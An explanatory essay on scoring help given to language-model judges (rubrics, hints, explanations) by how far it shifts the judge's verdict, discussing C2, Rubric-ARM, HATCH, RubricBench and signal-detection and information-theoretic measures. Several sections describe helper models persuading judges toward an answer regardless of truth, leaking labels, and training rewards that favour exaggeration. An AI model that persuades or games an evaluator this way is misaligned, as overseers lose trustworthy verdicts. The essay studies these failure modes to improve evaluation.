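# Labelling assistance by its effect on an evaluator's verdict: truth-tracking or persuasion?

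## What does it mean to call help "helpful" because it moved the judge?

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to grade the output of another. The grader may pick the better of two answers to a question, or accept or reject a single answer. Its verdicts are then used as benchmark scores or to train another model. These verdicts are often wrong, so researchers have tried giving the grader assistance, such as an explanation of an answer, a hint, or a list of things to check. One way to tell good assistance from bad is to call it helpful if it moves the grader toward the answer that a dataset marks as correct, and misleading if it moves the grader away from that answer.

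*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses an arithmetic question as an illustration: if two positive integers have a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112, what is the smallest possible value of their sum? Both candidate answers start correctly. The product of the two numbers is 896, and writing them as 8a and 8b leaves ab = 14, where a and b share no common factor. Answer A compares 1 × 14 and 2 × 7, which give sums of 120 and 72, and picks 72. Answer B omits 2 × 7 and gives 120. The dataset marks A as correct.

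Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model reads both answers and gives A a 0.45 probability of being better. Someone adds a criterion to the model's prompt, and the probability rises to 0.70. The criterion is then labelled "helpful".

The *judge*, or evaluator, is the model or person that gives the verdict. The *helper* is whoever writes the criterion, explanation or hint. The *label* is the answer or preference that the dataset marks as correct, which is usually, but not necessarily, the truth. The *verdict shift* is the change in the judge's probability for the labelled answer when the help is shown. The *effect label* is "helpful" if that shift is positive and "misleading" if it is negative.

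The verdict shift here is 0.70 − 0.45 = +0.25 in probability. The other common unit is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The judge starts at log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 and ends at log(0.70/0.30) = +0.85, a shift of about +1.05, so the odds on answer A nearly triple. The shift always has the same sign in both units, so the effect label is the same, but which help had the larger effect can depend on the unit. A criterion that takes a judge from 0.90 to 0.97 shifts the probability by 0.07, less than in the arithmetic case, but shifts the log-odds by 1.28, which is more. Kawabata and Sugawara use the probability difference to describe what criteria do to a judge and log-odds to sort criteria for training.

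Labelling help by its effect on the judge is attractive because no one has to rate the help itself. Human ratings of criteria or explanations are slow and expensive to collect, and they are of little use for anything else. The effect label requires only a judge that reports probabilities, plus questions with known answers or pairs of responses with a recorded preference, and large collections of both already exist. Kawabata and Sugawara give scale as their reason for using the method. They say most earlier methods took their *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that a judge is told to apply, from human annotators or proprietary models, which limited how far those methods could scale.

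### What the label can reflect

A judge can move toward the labelled answer for different reasons. Each of the following three pieces of help for the arithmetic question is two sentences long and could move the judge from 0.45 to 0.70.

- *Truth-tracking help*: "Check whether the answer lists every pair of whole numbers that multiply to 14 and share no common factor. Then check that it works out the sum for each pair and takes the smallest."
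- *Persuasive help*: "Answer A shows the care and clarity that any experienced mathematician would recognise. Its conclusion follows smoothly from its opening step and deserves your confidence."
- *Label leakage*: "The correct minimum is 72. Prefer the answer that gives 72."

All three texts are labelled "helpful", and all three shift the verdict by the same amount. They differ in how easily the same helper could adapt them to argue for the wrong answer, Answer B (120). The first has no honest counterpart that favours 120, because an answer that omits 2 × 7 fails the check. The second would work for B with one letter changed. The third would also work for B if the helper wrote 120 in place of 72 and the judge accepted the note without checking it.

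Truth-tracking help makes the judge more likely to accept right answers relative to wrong ones, whereas persuasive help makes the judge more likely to accept whatever answer it supports. Leaking the answer makes the judge correct on that question if the leaked answer is right, but it gives the judge no reasons for the verdict, so the judge is exactly as reliable as the helper's source.

Help can be persuasive without sounding like a sales pitch. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why Ethiopia has the second-lowest income per head at the end of a chart, then had it rewrite an explanation of that answer to be more persuasive. The plain version cites the right-hand end of the lines. One rewrite cites the same lines but adds appeals to a "standard everyone would agree on" and a "common-sense way of reading the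 graph", which carry no information about the chart.

Real help also tends to mix these kinds. For the arithmetic question, Kawabata and Sugawara print a rubric from their trained helper with two criteria. One is whether the answer includes all the pairs with no common factor and computes their sums, which is close to the truth-tracking text above. The other is whether the answer gives the minimum as 72 or "an incorrect minimal sum (e.g., 120)". The helper's prompt contains the question and both answers but not the label, so the helper must have reached 72 by solving the problem or by accepting one of the answers, and the rubric's single effect label covers both criteria.

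The label can also be wrong. If the dataset had marked 120 as correct, the check on pairs would move the judge away from the labelled answer, and the best of the three texts would be classified as "misleading". This matters less for arithmetic than for preference data, where the label records which of two responses somebody liked better and there may be no independent fact to compare it with.

### Hits, false acceptances and two measures

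Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists applications including lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts, and the theory applies with little change to judges of answers. The judge forms an impression of how good each answer is and accepts the answer if that impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary enough that some wrong answers make a better impression than some right ones.

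Two rates describe the result. The *hit rate* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The *false acceptance rate*, which psychologists call the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Two measures follow from them:

d' = z(hits) − z(false acceptances)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false acceptances)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Discriminability*, d', is the distance between the average impression from right answers and the average from wrong ones, in standard deviations. At zero the judge cannot tell them apart. The *decision criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means that the judge accepts readily, a positive c that it is strict. (This "criterion" is a threshold, and has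 nothing to do with the criteria in a rubric.)

Invented figures show how the measures separate two kinds of help. In this example, a judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, each with help that supports or tests it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Persuasive help | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
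| Truth-tracking help | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |

Both kinds of help raise the judge's acceptance of right answers from 69% to 84%, so right answers alone can't distinguish them. We need the wrong answers to see that the persuaded judge has lowered its threshold for accepting answers and become no better at telling right from wrong. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test items of only one type and report an accuracy score.

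Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two measures even when the test includes both types. Wixted compares a person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% to another with 98% and 50%. The first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet d' is about 2 for both, so the gap comes entirely from the second person's greater readiness to say yes. The accuracy column in the table has the opposite problem, barely changing under persuasion because the judge accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

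A rise in d' counts against pure persuasion, but it doesn't rule out leakage. Correct leaked answers make the judge accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they raise d' just as good reasons do.

In the opening case, the judge chooses between two answers. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that such forced-choice tasks involve no criterion, since the judge picks whichever option makes the stronger impression and cannot say yes to both. Pairwise judges are still open to this kind of persuasion, because the help can favour one side. To measure it, we can treat the choice as a yes/no question about the answer that the help supports, and count how often the judge chooses that answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong. Those two rates can go into the formulas above, and a general tendency to follow the helper then appears as a negative c.

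d' is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes/no verdicts. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers commonly add half a case to each count of acceptances and one to each total before computing the rates.

Conventions also differ between papers. Some authors omit the minus sign in c. Cai and colleagues count accepting a right answer as a hit, as here, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to whether a language model acts when it should. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment on language models that oversee recommendations, counts rejecting an error as a hit, so its "false alarms" are rejections of good recommendations, nearly the opposite of false acceptances.

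### How a judge's score trains a model

Effect labels matter beyond evaluation because they can be used to train both judges and helpers. Most of this training relies on three techniques.

A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score that stands in for human preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to train one. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores r until they predict the choices. This assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The gap between two scores is then the log-odds of the preference, so the verdict shift of 1.05 in the opening case has the same effect as adding 1.05 points to Answer A's score. Some reward models write out a comparison before giving a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*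 (Lambert, 2025) treats these "generative" reward models as equivalent to a language model acting as judge.

In *reinforcement learning from a judge's score*, another model produces answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The standard version maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of its starting version. Rafailov and colleagues explain this penalty partly by the fact that the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from. Lambert distinguishes these methods from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer type for domains where correctness can be checked.

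Rubric scores fall on the judge's side of that distinction. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run of this type, which took 50 steps and cost about $12 in judge fees. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. The researchers generated new answers and graded them with a different model to test whether the gain depended on the judge. The result was in the same direction, but they considered it inconclusive.

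*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the score of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model π is to produce it than the starting model π₀ was, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The common term cancels when one subtracts two scores. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

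loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Each update makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, with the largest steps on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The texts don't have to be answers. Kawabata and Sugawara use a "helpful" rubric as y⁺ and a "misleading" one as y⁻, which trains the helper to write more rubrics like those that moved the judge toward the label.

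## How are explanations, criteria and hints labelled this way in practice?

C2, the method that produced the two-part rubric for the arithmetic question, uses the effect label twice: to train a helper to write rubrics that move a judge toward the labelled answer, and to train the judge to tell such rubrics from ones that would mislead it. Kawabata and Sugawara ran it on two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Tulu3-8B-SFT. In each run, the helper and judge started as the same base model and became separate models only through training.

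### From sixteen rubrics to one training pair

For each question, the judge first compares the two answers without a rubric. The *margin* is the log-probability that it gives the labelled answer minus the log-probability that it gives the other one, which equals the log-odds from the opening example. Call the starting margin m₀. The helper then writes 16 rubrics, and the judge compares the answers again under each rubric r, which gives 16 new margins m(r). Two thresholds sort the rubrics:

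helpful: m(r) > max(0, m₀)

misleading: m(r) < min(0, m₀)

Kawabata and Sugawara keep only the helpful rubric with the highest margin and the misleading rubric with the lowest. If either kind is missing, they sample again up to five times and drop the question if it still is.

In the arithmetic case, the judge initially gives Answer A a probability of 0.45, so m₀ = −0.20. Here are invented margins for five of the sixteen rubrics.

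| Rubric | Margin with rubric | Probability of A | Shift in margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.85 | 0.70 | +1.05 | Helpful, kept |
| 2 | +0.10 | 0.52 | +0.30 | Helpful, not kept |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.48 | +0.10 | No label |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.35 | −0.40 | Misleading, not kept |
| 5 | −1.30 | 0.21 | −1.10 | Misleading, kept |

Rubric 3 moved the judge toward the right answer, but not far enough to change the verdict, so it gets no label. Similarly, if the judge had started at +1.50 (a probability of 0.82), a rubric that lowered it to +0.20 (0.55) would get no label, despite the large drop. So a "helpful" rubric in C2 must both shift the verdict in the positive direction and leave the judge choosing the labelled answer.

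Of 5,000 training questions, 4,903 yielded a complete pair with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3. So on more than nine questions in ten, the same model could write one rubric that led the judge to the labelled answer and another that led it to the opposite one. Some of this may be noise, because the judge writes an analysis before its verdict, and a different analysis can change the verdict under the same rubric. Picking the most extreme of 16 margins (or of up to 96, after resampling) will therefore select some that are extreme by chance.

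Kawabata and Sugawara tested single, randomly sampled rubrics on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. In the hard pairs, the rejected answer is better presented than the preferred one. Most shifts in the judge's probability were close to zero. Harmful shifts clearly outnumbered useful ones with Tulu3, but the two were more balanced with Qwen3.

### Training the helper and the judge

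The helper learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation. Both rubrics in a pair moved the judge strongly, so they differ mostly in the direction they moved it. That counts in C2's favour, because forceful writing alone does not distinguish the helpful rubric from the misleading one.

The helper's prompt contains the question, the two answers and a set of instructions. The helper has to work out the intent of the question, describe an ideal answer, and then write yes/no questions under the headings of helpfulness, completeness, safety and instruction-following.

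C2's judge learns by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The judge trains both with and without rubrics. When it has a rubric, it must label it "helpful" or "misleading" before choosing an answer. Its reward has three parts, each added if the judge succeeds and subtracted if it fails: 0.6 for choosing the labelled answer, 0.3 for matching the rubric's effect label and 0.1 for using the right format. A judge that picks the right answer but calls a misleading rubric helpful scores 0.4 out of a possible 1.0, and one that identifies the misleading rubric but picks the wrong answer scores −0.2.

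In use, the trained helper writes one rubric. If the judge labels the rubric helpful, the judge's verdict stands. If the judge labels it misleading, the system discards the rubric and has the judge decide again without one. In one printed example, the task was to write a program that splits a string into words separated by commas or spaces. The rubric included a check on how the code treats "words that contain commas", which makes no sense when commas are separators. The judge noted this error, rejected the rubric and chose the right program.

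It's less clear what the judge has learned in general. It is trained to call a rubric helpful if the rubric moved the base model toward the label. A judge that can already identify the better answer can meet that target by calling a rubric helpful whenever it favours that answer. The prompt makes this more likely by describing a misleading rubric partly as one that "would lead to selecting the wrong response". This makes it hard to separate trust in the rubric from agreement with its conclusion.

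### Do C2's rubrics make the judge more accurate?

Before training anything on effect labels, Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether rubric quality matters. They had GPT-5 rate rubrics from 1 to 5 and picked 300 hard RM-Bench questions that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2). Without a rubric, the Qwen3 judge was right on 61.0% of them. Good rubrics raised that to 74.7% and poor ones lowered it to 49.3%. Tulu3 was right on 50.3% without a rubric, 58.5% with good ones and 39.6% with poor ones.

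These gaps are large, but the rating is not independent of the label. GPT-5 saw both answers, and although it wasn't told which one the dataset preferred, a model that strong can usually work that out. Its instructions reserve the top score for rubrics that would "reliably guide any evaluator to the correct quality judgment" and the bottom score for those that would lead evaluators astray. The finding that highly rated rubrics led the judge to the right answer is therefore partly circular, because the ratings already depended in part on whether a rubric pointed to that answer.

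In one pair of examples, the question is where an apple is after somebody puts a plate on top of it in the kitchen and then carries the plate to the dining room. A rubric with a score of 4 has the judge check that the answer mentions "that the apple did not move with the plate", which reveals the solution. A rubric with a score of 1 has the judge check only that the answer explains the apple's location accurately, although its analysis correctly places the apple in the kitchen. Kawabata and Sugawara fault the second example for describing the apple as hidden under the plate, though that seems a fair description of an apple with a plate on top.

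Results on separate benchmarks are better evidence. The plain judge in the table is the same base model, trained by GRPO on the same preferences but without rubrics. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| | Plain judge | With untrained model's rubrics | C2 | Plain judge with a 32B model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: RewardBench | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3: RM-Bench | 81.3 | 81.3 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
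| Qwen3: RewardBench2 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3: JudgeBench | 60.1 | 60.8 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Tulu3: RewardBench | 73.7 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Tulu3: RM-Bench | 64.9 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 77.7 |
| Tulu3: RewardBench2 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 59.6 |
| Tulu3: JudgeBench | 35.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 59.2 |

C2 beats the plain judge in all eight comparisons. The widely quoted gain of 6.5 points is the largest, and Tulu3 gains only 0.7 points on the same benchmark. C2 also uses about two and a half times as much text per verdict, so Kawabata and Sugawara let the plain judge use the same amount by making repeated attempts and taking a majority vote. On RewardBench, C2 still led by two to three points with Tulu3 and by about two with Qwen3.

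Neither the helper nor the judge has access to the label on these benchmarks, so a helper that had only learned to pass on the label couldn't produce these gains. Indiscriminate persuasion couldn't produce them either, because a helper that argued equally well for either answer would mislead the judge as often as it helped.

The helper can also leak its own verdict, because it sees both answers and can write into the rubric which one it thinks is better. It sometimes does this. In a rubric for a question about making soap bubbles, the helper wrote that "Assistant B excels in Completeness and Helpfulness" and called Assistant A incomplete before listing any criteria. The judge declared that rubric helpful and chose B. B was the better answer, since A recommended vinegar and no soap, but the judge had seen the helper's verdict as well as its criteria. There is no control in which a helper trained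 the same way gives only its verdict. If the judge gained as much from that helper, the criteria would be adding nothing.

The last column of the table shows how large such an effect might be. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B raise the Tulu3 judge's JudgeBench score from 35.8% to 59.2%, close to what the smaller Qwen3 judge scores on its own. JudgeBench contains problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the score would rise like this whether the larger model had supplied good criteria or had solved the problems itself.

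Training seems to improve the quality of the rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara examined 80 rubrics from the base Qwen3 model and 80 from the trained helper, without knowing which was which. The share with no fault rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share with only vague criteria fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. However, the share that imposed requirements beyond the question rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. Their list of faults did not include stating the answer or the winner, so the exercise did not measure leakage.

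### Which part of C2 does the work?

In ablations that remove one component at a time, Kawabata and Sugawara find that the judge's scepticism contributes most to performance. Averaged over three benchmarks, the full system scores 83.5% with Qwen3 and 64.5% with Tulu3.

- Rubrics from an untrained helper cost 1.5 and 1.2 points respectively.
- A plain judge that cannot reject rubrics costs 2.3 and 1.8 points.
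- Training without any misleading rubrics costs 2.8 and 3.6 points.

The last change affects both models, because the helper then only imitates helpful rubrics and the judge never sees a bad one. In the Tulu3 result, that version averages 60.9%, slightly below the 61.4% that the plain judge reaches on the same benchmarks without rubrics. Training only on texts that had moved a judge toward the correct verdict was not enough to improve on the plain judge here.

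We can also isolate the effect of the helper's training by comparing the plain judge, which was not trained to reject rubrics, with and without the trained helper's rubrics. For Qwen3, the rubrics raise the judge's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points across the three benchmarks. For Tulu3, they raise it by 2.4 points on RewardBench and 2.2 on RewardBench2, but lower it by 0.7 on RM-Bench. The helper did learn something from effect labels that carries over to new questions, but the benefit is modest.

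Scepticism about rubrics helps most when many of them are poor. On the same 300 questions, Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90%. The plain Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, whereas C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, C2 did slightly worse than the plain judge when only 10% of rubrics were poor, apparently because the weaker model rejected useful ones.

The training pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from an AI system rather than from people. During training, a rubric therefore counted as "helpful" if it moved a small model's verdict toward that AI system's preference.

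This makes the tests with checkable answers especially valuable. Kawabata and Sugawara had Qwen3 write 16 solutions to each problem and let each judge pick one. C2 picked a correct answer for 47.5% of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, compared with 44.4% for the plain judge. On 500 mathematics problems the figures were 92.6% and 90.2%. These gains amount to only six more science questions and twelve more mathematics problems, but they measure correctness rather than preference. Models trained on C2's verdicts also improved. For example, Tulu3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 19.0% to 25.0%. Those gains are weaker evidence because another language model decides which response wins.

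### Hiding the answers from the helper

C2 measures how much a rubric shifts the judge's verdict, but other methods check only whether the final verdict matches a known preference. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model infers a rubric from answers with known preferences, then judges the same answers using that rubric, which is kept only if the verdict matches the label. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same filter to the rubrics in its training data. This filter doesn't compare the result with the judge's margin without the rubric, so a useless rubric passes whenever the judge would have been right anyway.

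The helper in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) is given even more information. Its prompt marks one answer as preferred and requests two to six criteria that this answer meets "strictly more" than the other. Each criterion must also be specific and reusable, which should discourage criteria that merely name the winner. Still, a helper that has the label can choose any difference that fits it, including an accidental one.

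Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Rubric-ARM, gives the helper only the user's request. The helper writes its rubric before seeing either answer, so it cannot write down which one it prefers. Under its instructions, a criterion is also invalid if it contains topic-specific references such as names, places or numbers. The helper doesn't strictly follow that rule, since one of its printed rubrics requires the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source", but the user had asked for them.

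Both models in Rubric-ARM are trained with the same reward, which is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the dataset's preference and 0 if it doesn't. The judge also gets a bonus for correct format. Training updates the judge for a while with the helper frozen, then the helper with the judge frozen, and repeats. The reward doesn't measure improvement over judging without a rubric, but GRPO does compare rubrics with each other, reinforcing a rubric only if it does better than others for the same request.

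A reward based on one verdict per rubric is noisy, and Xu and colleagues work out how noisy. Let p be the probability that the judge is right under a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the rubric's log-probability, the direction in which training would push the helper to make that rubric more likely. The variance of the helper's updates is then

E[p(1 − p)‖u‖²] + Var(p·u)

The left-hand term comes from the judge's inconsistency under a single rubric and is largest when p = 0.5. The right-hand term comes from differences between rubrics. Training the judge on a fixed rubric removes this second source of noise, so they train the judge first. Their proof that the helper's updates are noisier relies on an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients, but the experimental result is consistent with it. Reversing the order lowers average accuracy over ten test sets from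 74.8% to 72.4%.

The same average is 70.1% for an earlier system of the same size that imitates ready-made rubrics without reinforcement learning, and 58.9% for the untrained base model, which writes and applies its own rubrics. In an example that shows the rubrics at their best, a user grimly describes armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. The description distracts two other trained judges, and one of them picks an answer about real wars. The Rubric-ARM helper's first requirement is that the response directly address thumb wars, and the judge then picks the right answer.

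The helper writes its rubric without seeing the answers, so the rubric has to tell them apart by their qualities. This removes the most direct route for leakage, but the helper and judge can still learn a shared taste from the labels. If the people or models behind the labels liked long answers, the helper could learn to demand thoroughness and the judge could learn to interpret that as length. We also can't tell how much the rubrics improved, because the ablations vary only the order of training and the format bonus, and none trains the helper alone against an unchanged judge. The helper also starts by imitating synthetic rubrics, and the main training uses data from *OpenRubrics*, whose own rubrics came from labelled pairs.

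### How do these rubrics compare with human ones?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge gains from a good rubric whose writer saw only the instruction. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for instance because the rejected answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Several models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric.

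| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges start below 50% accuracy because the selection favoured pairs with misleading surface features. Their own rubrics help a little, and human rubrics add another 22 to 28 points across the seven models tested. This gap between self-written and human rubrics barely depended on how strong the model was, and extra computation didn't close it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, so the gap may be smaller now.

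One user's question about savings gives a sum of 120,000 and a period of 30 years, but no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that notices the gap and asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so it rewards an answer that invents a rate of 3% and penalises one that asks. Across five methods of generating rubrics with a model, 54% to 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these criteria "hallucinations", although some may be reasonable ones that the annotators left out.

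None of the model-written rubrics here came from a helper trained on effect labels, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well C2 or Rubric-ARM would do. But it does show that help can be very effective without any knowledge of the answers being judged. We therefore can't justify letting a helper see those answers by claiming that good criteria are impossible otherwise.

### Scoring help after taking it away

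Removing the help before the test also prevents it from giving away the answer. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Evaluating Explanations* for explanations of a classifier's decisions. A "student" model learns to predict the outputs of a "teacher" model, such as whether it labels a film review positive. During training, the student also receives the words that the explanation highlights, but at the test it receives only new reviews. The explanations' value is how much more often the student agrees with the teacher after this training than after training without explanations. Older simulatability scores, which also measure how well someone predicts a model's output, often leave the explanation in place during the test.

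To see whether their score was easy to cheat, Pruthi and colleagues built an explanation that contained nothing but the label. It highlighted the first tenth of the words if the teacher's output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. Anyone who knew the code would get a perfect score in a test that shows the explanation, but their test withholds it, and there the code mostly didn't help. With 1,000 training examples, one student trained without explanations agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of reviews. Training with the coded explanations lowered this to 82.8%, while the best real method raised it to 93.9%. One weak student did do better with the coded explanations than the control (77.4% against 71.1%), but randomly chosen words also raised its agreement, to 75.8%.

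The same idea is harder to apply to people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlighted words, then predicted the teacher model's output on 20 reviews without highlights. Those who had seen random highlights scored 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for those who had seen highlights from two real methods, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, use both the effect of the help and its removal for hints on mathematics problems. Their method, HATCH, starts when a model fails a problem in all eight attempts. Such a problem gives GRPO no training signal, because no attempt is better than the others. The same model then reads the reference solution, writes four hints, and tries the problem eight more times with each hint. An automatic checker marks the final answers. A hint's reward depends on how much it raises the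 success rate and how much more probable it makes a successful solution. A related method, Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, also scores explanations by how they change a student's probabilities.

Success with hints turned out to be a poor guide to success without them. More hints per problem made the model improve faster at first, but its unaided accuracy later declined. The updates that taught it to solve problems with hints were often nearly at right angles to those that taught it to solve them alone, so progress on one brought little progress on the other. Wang and colleagues call this "hinted reward shift". Their remedy is to give hinted attempts less weight as the model begins to succeed unaided:

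weight = κp^γ, limited to between 0 and 1

Here p is the fraction of problems where every unaided attempt fails, out of those where at least one fails, smoothed over time. The constant κ sets the overall strength. They found that γ = 5 worked best. With that value, halving p divides the weight by 32 before the limits apply.

All scores come from tests without hints. Averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 38.0% before training, 47.6% after ordinary GRPO and 53.8% with HATCH. With a fixed weight on the hinted attempts, it scored 45.0%, worse than never using hints. Part of the gain came from rewarding the hint-writing, since training with hints from the current model but without that reward gave 50.2%.

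The reward does not penalize hints that give the answer away. The hint-writer is given the full solution, the checker checks only the final answer, and Wang and colleagues describe no check for hints that state it. The tests without hints offer some protection, because a model that had only copied answers from its hints would have little to use on new problems. But those tests measure the combined effect of the hints, and the reward for each hint still comes from attempts made with that hint available.

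## What does the rule reward in theory?

HATCH rewards a hint for raising a student's success rate, and C2 keeps the rubric that pushes the judge furthest toward the label. Under three conditions, a reward of this kind measures exactly how much the help reveals about the correct answer. The helper must write without knowing the label, the judge must update its beliefs correctly, and the score must be the logarithm of the judge's probability for the label, averaged over every case, including those where the help did damage.

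Write X for the question and its candidate answers, M for the help and Y for the label. Then

average gain = E[log p(Y|X,M) − log p(Y|X)] = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,M) = I(Y;M|X)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. I is mutual information, the amount by which M reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X. This is the *informativeness* of the help. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of a signal as the most it can reduce a decision-maker's expected loss. When the loss is logarithmic, that value is the same mutual information.

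Suppose a judge is undecided between two answers, and a helper that is right 80% of the time names one of them. If the judge knows this record, it raises its probability for the named answer to 0.80. Its log-probability for the correct answer rises by 0.47 when the helper is right and falls by 0.92 when the helper is wrong, so the average gain is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. The helper is useful, but a fifth of its messages would get the effect label "misleading".

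Suppose the helper picks a side at random and persuades the judge to move to 0.85 on that side. The gain is 0.53 half the time and the loss is 1.20 the other half, an average of −0.34. Under this rule, persuasion without information therefore has a negative average score, as long as the losses are included.

The reward also depends on whether shifts are measured in log-probability or log-odds. In log-odds, the random advocate's gains and losses cancel to exactly zero, but averaging the shifts rewards exaggeration. If a helper is right 60% of the time, a judge that moves to 0.60, matching the helper's accuracy, has an average shift of 0.08, while one that moves to 0.99 averages 0.92. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) note in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that only "proper" scoring rules give people an incentive to report what they really believe. Log-probability is a proper rule, but log-odds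 isn't. C2 mostly avoids the problem because it ranks rubrics within a single question, where both units give the same order.

Some training methods come close to the sound version. In *RLP* (2025), a language model writes a short thought before predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its reward is the log-probability of the actual token with the thought, minus the log-probability from a baseline that predicts without one. The model doesn't see the token before writing the thought, so it can't copy the token, and the average reward equals the reduction in prediction error. *OPE* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems with checkable answers, treating a higher log-likelihood of the correct answer as evidence that the reasoning contains more information.

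### When the judge makes mistakes

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from information the judge already has cannot improve a perfectly rational judge's performance, so such a judge would have no use for most rubrics. One example is the advice to list every pair of numbers that multiply to 14. The question already determines the answer, so H(Y|X) and the advice's informativeness are both zero. A real judge that gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 could still benefit a great deal from the advice.

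Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt the formula to judges of limited ability. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the judge is able to use. Then

I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|M)

where H_V(Y|M) is the lowest average value of −log f(Y|M) that any rule f in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the same without M. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it, and decrypting it creates usable information. A rubric that sets out the steps of a calculation can help a weak judge in the same way.

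This quantity describes the best rule available to the judge, and a judge may well use a worse one. To allow for that, let D₀ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the judge's own when it has no help, and D₁ the same with help. Then

average gain = I(Y;M|X) + D₀ − D₁

Amin and colleagues prove the case where D₀ is zero, so the person decides perfectly alone but may misuse advice. Advice then does harm whenever the loss from misusing it exceeds the information in it. The arithmetic rubric is the reverse case, where I is zero and any gain comes from bringing the judge closer to the probabilities it should have had from the start.

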